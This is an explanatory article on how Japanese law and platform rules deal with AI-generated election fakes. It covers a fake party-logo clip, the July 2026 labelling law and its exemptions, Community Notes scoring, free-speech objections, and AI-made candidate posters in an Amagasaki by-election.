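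The law obliges the companies to answer, not to delete. A platform that removes a post risks a claim from the person who posted it, and one that leaves it up risks a claim from the victim. A special rule for elections reduces the first risk. A guide from the industry council on the platform law, last revised in June 2025, explains the procedure:

1. A candidate or party identifies the post, explains how it damages their reputation, and states that it is material for or against someone's election.
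2. The platform checks who is asking and forwards the complaint to the person who posted it.
3. If that person does not object within two days, the platform may remove the post without owing them damages. Outside elections, the period is seven days.

The Alliance could have used this procedure, which protects parties as well as candidates. But the rule covers only material distributed from the first day of the official campaign to the day before the vote, here 27 January to 7 February. A post from 20 January that stayed online would not qualify, though another user's quotation of it on 30 January would.

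The two days begin on the day after the inquiry reaches the person who posted the material. An inquiry that arrived on 5 February would have given that person until the end of 7 February, the last day of the campaign, and one that arrived a day later would have given them until the end of polling day. Someone who posted a fake anonymously could also object, and the platform would then lose this protection, though it could still remove the post under its own terms of use.

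If a post does not show a way to contact the sender, a platform may delete it without waiting once a candidate or party complains and the platform confirms the omission. But the guide counts a social media account as contact information, so this provision would rarely work against an anonymous account on X. It is more useful against an unsigned web page.

Companies also differ in how readily they remove defamatory posts. 春夏冬 reported that X, in written answers to a ministry panel, referred to the judgment of the courts. A court judgment would have come much too late for the February election.

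### The platforms' own rules

Since 2024, YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic video made or altered with AI, including video that made a real person appear to do something they had not done. It showed a notice with the video, made the notice more prominent for sensitive subjects such as elections, and could add one if the creator didn't. TikTok also required labels on realistic AI video, and it banned some fakes even if they were labeled, including those that misled people about matters of public importance. X prohibited deceptive manipulated media likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion, but made allowances for satire.

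The logo clip would have needed a label on YouTube and TikTok. On X, the decision would have depended on a judgement about how much confusion the clip was likely to cause. No report on the clip mentions a label or removal by any of the three platforms, but platforms rarely announce decisions about single posts, so this is weak evidence that none acted.

### How a crowd-written note reaches readers

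X also lets volunteers add context to a post through Community Notes. One volunteer writes a note, others rate whether it is helpful, and X displays it publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. The basic scoring model, which X has published, predicts each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's general helpfulness, which has to reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

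Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that the average rating is 0.5 and that all raters are equally generous. Supporters of the Alliance have a viewpoint of +1 and its opponents −1. If every supporter finds a note helpful and no opponent does, the ratings fit the formula with *i*ₙ = 0 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. The model attributes the praise to political agreement, so the note stays hidden. If both groups find it helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.5 and the note appears. (The real program also pulls extreme scores towards zero, so a few ratings are not enough.)

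This system makes it harder for one political camp to publish notes against the other, but it takes time. Someone has to notice the post, find a source and write a note, and then enough raters from different camps have to see it. Much of a popular post's audience may have seen the post by then. People who saw the clip early and never returned to it would probably have missed the correction.

A note on the logo clip should have been easier to agree on than most, because anyone could compare the emblem with the party's real logo. No account of the clip mentions a note. A note would not have guaranteed that anyone had checked the clip properly. Furuta finds notes useful for context but has also seen biased and mistaken ones. He cites an analysis of 6,519 notes on Meta's platforms in the month before the US midterms, which found that many of the political notes offered context or opinion instead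 of a strict fact-check.

### The labelling law of July 2026

Japan's debate about election falsehoods on social media began before the logo clip. It started with events including the 2024 election for governor of Hyogo Prefecture, according to 竜門 (2026), in *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ 24年兵庫県知事選など発端に議論 偽情報規制、AI表示義務化 参院政治改革特別委*. On 27 May 2026 the ruling and opposition parties agreed to require labels on AI-made election images and videos that people might mistake for real footage, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections* (2026) reported. The bill's joint sponsors included the LDP and the Alliance, the party that the clip had targeted.

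The Diet passed the bill on 13 July. According to the internal affairs ministry's outline, the law takes effect on 1 March 2027 and applies only to elections whose official campaigns begin on or after that date. It will first apply on a large scale in the nationwide local elections. 日本時事新聞's *統一地方選の期日特例法が成立 4月11日・25日投票に* (2026) gives the dates as 11 April 2027 for prefectures and the largest cities and 25 April for other municipalities.

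The final text adds two duties to the Public Offices Election Act. Under the new Article 142-5, anyone who distributes election material online must label any image or video in it that AI has made or altered. Minor alterations are exempt, as are pictures that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. The ministry's one-page summary gives illustrations and animation as examples of the second exemption. The article refers to images and video, so a fake recording with only audio seems to fall outside it.

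Under the new first paragraph of Article 142-7, people who use the internet in connection with an election must not harm its fairness by publishing false matters or distorted facts about a candidate. The wording closely follows the existing crime in Article 235, but it doesn't require the purpose of preventing someone's election. The new duty therefore also covers people who post something carelessly as a joke, without meaning to affect the result.

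Neither duty carries a penalty. In the official text, the amendment changes the two lists of campaign penalties only by removing punishments for breaking old rules about election emails. A deliberate lie about a candidate, labeled or not, is still punishable under Article 235 by up to four years in prison.

The amended platform law requires the nine designated companies to reduce the harm that false, distorted or illegal information does to fair elections. They must publish an annual account of what they did. In October the ministry proposed a guideline and invited comments until 24 November. It suggests nine kinds of measures, which include:

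- stopping payments to accounts that profit from harmful election posts
- detecting AI-made content and warning users even if the person who posted it did not label it
- showing official information from candidates and parties more prominently
- adding warnings to posts that fact-checkers consider probably false
- acting against networks that use programs or large numbers of devices to spread posts

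春夏冬 reported that each company may choose its own measures and that the government cannot punish it for a poor choice. Penalties apply only to failures in reporting. A company that fails to give the ministry a required report, or gives a false one, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen. If it ignores an order to publish its annual account properly, the fine can reach 100 million yen.

### Would the law have stopped the logo clip?

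An anonymous deceiver would have no reason to obey the labelling rule. Breaking it carries no penalty, and a "made with AI" label would have ruined a clip that relied on viewers believing it. Honest parties and candidates will probably comply, but that could help deceivers if voters come to assume that unlabelled videos are real.

A copy of the logo clip posted between 16 and 26 January would not have needed a label either, because the duty to label material that attacks a candidate lasts only from the first day of the official campaign to polling day. In town and village elections, where the official campaign lasts five days, the duty will apply for six days, including polling day.

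The dancing video looked filmed, so a court might decide that someone could mistake it for real footage. But if its maker was only joking, it may have been neither campaign material nor an attempt to defeat anyone, in which case the duty would not apply. The rule fits the logo clip better, because a communist emblem two weeks before a vote is hard to explain except as an attack.

The law could still have helped through the platforms, which must now respond to illegal election information. An unlabelled fake would have broken a legal duty, even though that duty carries no penalty. A company that detected the clip could add a warning or stop its maker from earning money without first identifying the maker. The company would have to be willing to act and able to recognise AI video, and that ability is limited. Furuta argues that platforms should show users the basis for such warnings and how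 accurate they are.

Critics called the reform weak before it passed. J-CAST ニュース said it had basically no penalties and left matters to the companies. Kazunori Kawamura, a political scientist at Takushoku University, told the outlet that election commissions, police and platforms should work together, because people outside a constituency can now interfere in its election. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026) quoted one of the sponsors, Ichiro Aisawa of the LDP, who expected public opinion and users' choice of platform to push companies to act. That may be optimistic, since people seldom leave a large social network over how it handles an election.

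The law also does not specify how a label should look. According to 春夏冬, an expert on a ministry panel pointed out this gap, while the US state of Utah prescribes the wording. A tiny notice at the end of a long video might therefore comply with the Japanese rule without informing many viewers.

### Free speech and official control

The JCP raised the main objections in the lower house committee, though the committee approved the bill unanimously. According to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, JCP lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa feared that even a ban without penalties would discourage ordinary voters from campaigning. A cautious person who is unsure whether a court would call a sharp summary of a candidate's record "distorted" may decide to post nothing.

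Shiokawa also objected to a government minister writing guidelines about election campaigns. Cabinet members usually want to be re-elected, and at the time Takaichi was denying that her team had spread attack videos. The LDP sponsor, Eikei Suzuki, replied that the guidelines would follow agreements in a council of all the parties. This makes it harder for one party to control the guidelines, but parties outside the Diet have less protection.

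The draft guideline doesn't require companies to delete particular posts, and it treats deletion as inappropriate where a milder measure would work. It also asks companies to publish their criteria, explain their decisions to the people affected and avoid favouring any viewpoint without good reason. The ministry gave no examples of harmful posts because companies might take them as instructions and delete too much.

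A label is also a fairly mild restriction. A satirist can still publish an AI video of Noda and Saito as long as it is labeled as AI-generated. Compulsory deletion would be more effective against a clip like the fake logo announcement, but more dangerous if officials or companies mistook a true post for a fake. The lack of penalties protects speech but leaves the rule with little force against people who intend to deceive.

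As an alternative, Shiokawa proposed lifting Japan's ban on door-to-door canvassing and its tight limits on printed election material, and reviving public debates between candidates. The restrictions leave candidates few ways to answer an online falsehood in person. Noda and Saito could easily have shown the real logo at a public debate, though only voters who attended or watched would have seen it.

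### The Amagasaki posters

A city council by-election in Amagasaki, Hyogo Prefecture, showed how little the rules in force in November 2026 covered. Twelve candidates competed for one seat on 15 November, and at least four used posters that appeared to show AI-generated people. News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan* reported that the man on Hiroyoshi Hara's poster was not Hara. An official who had met Hara said the two looked completely different.

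The city's election commission found no legal grounds to remove the posters. The Public Offices Election Act regulated the size of posters and required them to name those responsible. After people filled poster boards with sexual images and other unrelated material during Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, the Diet required posters to show the candidate's name clearly and banned content that damaged someone's reputation or offended public morals. It did not require candidates to show their own faces. An official told reporters that freedom of political activity and expression prevented the commission from removing a poster merely because its picture was misleading.

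Article 235 probably doesn't help either. Its first paragraph sets a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen for candidates who lie about themselves to win votes. It covers only lies about listed subjects, such as occupation, career and party membership, and a face isn't one of them. The ban on false statements meant to prevent someone's election doesn't fit a candidate's own poster.

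The labelling duty was not yet in force, and it would not have covered the paper posters because it applies only to material distributed online. If a candidate posted the same pictures on X in April 2027, he would have to label them unless they were plainly artificial. That exemption might apply to some of the Amagasaki pictures, since one resident thought they were obviously made with AI, but it would be harder to claim for a realistic portrait of a man who did not exist.

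The use of public money was also in question, because each candidate could receive up to about 610,000 yen for printing posters. All four candidates were connected to Hikoharu Konishi, a former prefectural assembly member. He or his secretary had submitted their registrations. Reporters could not find the candidates, and officials had little power to make them appear in person.

Ono Planning Office, a local company that has made posters for more than 1,000 campaigns, also uses AI, but only to correct photographs of the real candidates. It brightens skin, removes moles and takes reflections out of glasses. Removing a reflection would almost certainly count as a minor alteration under the new law.
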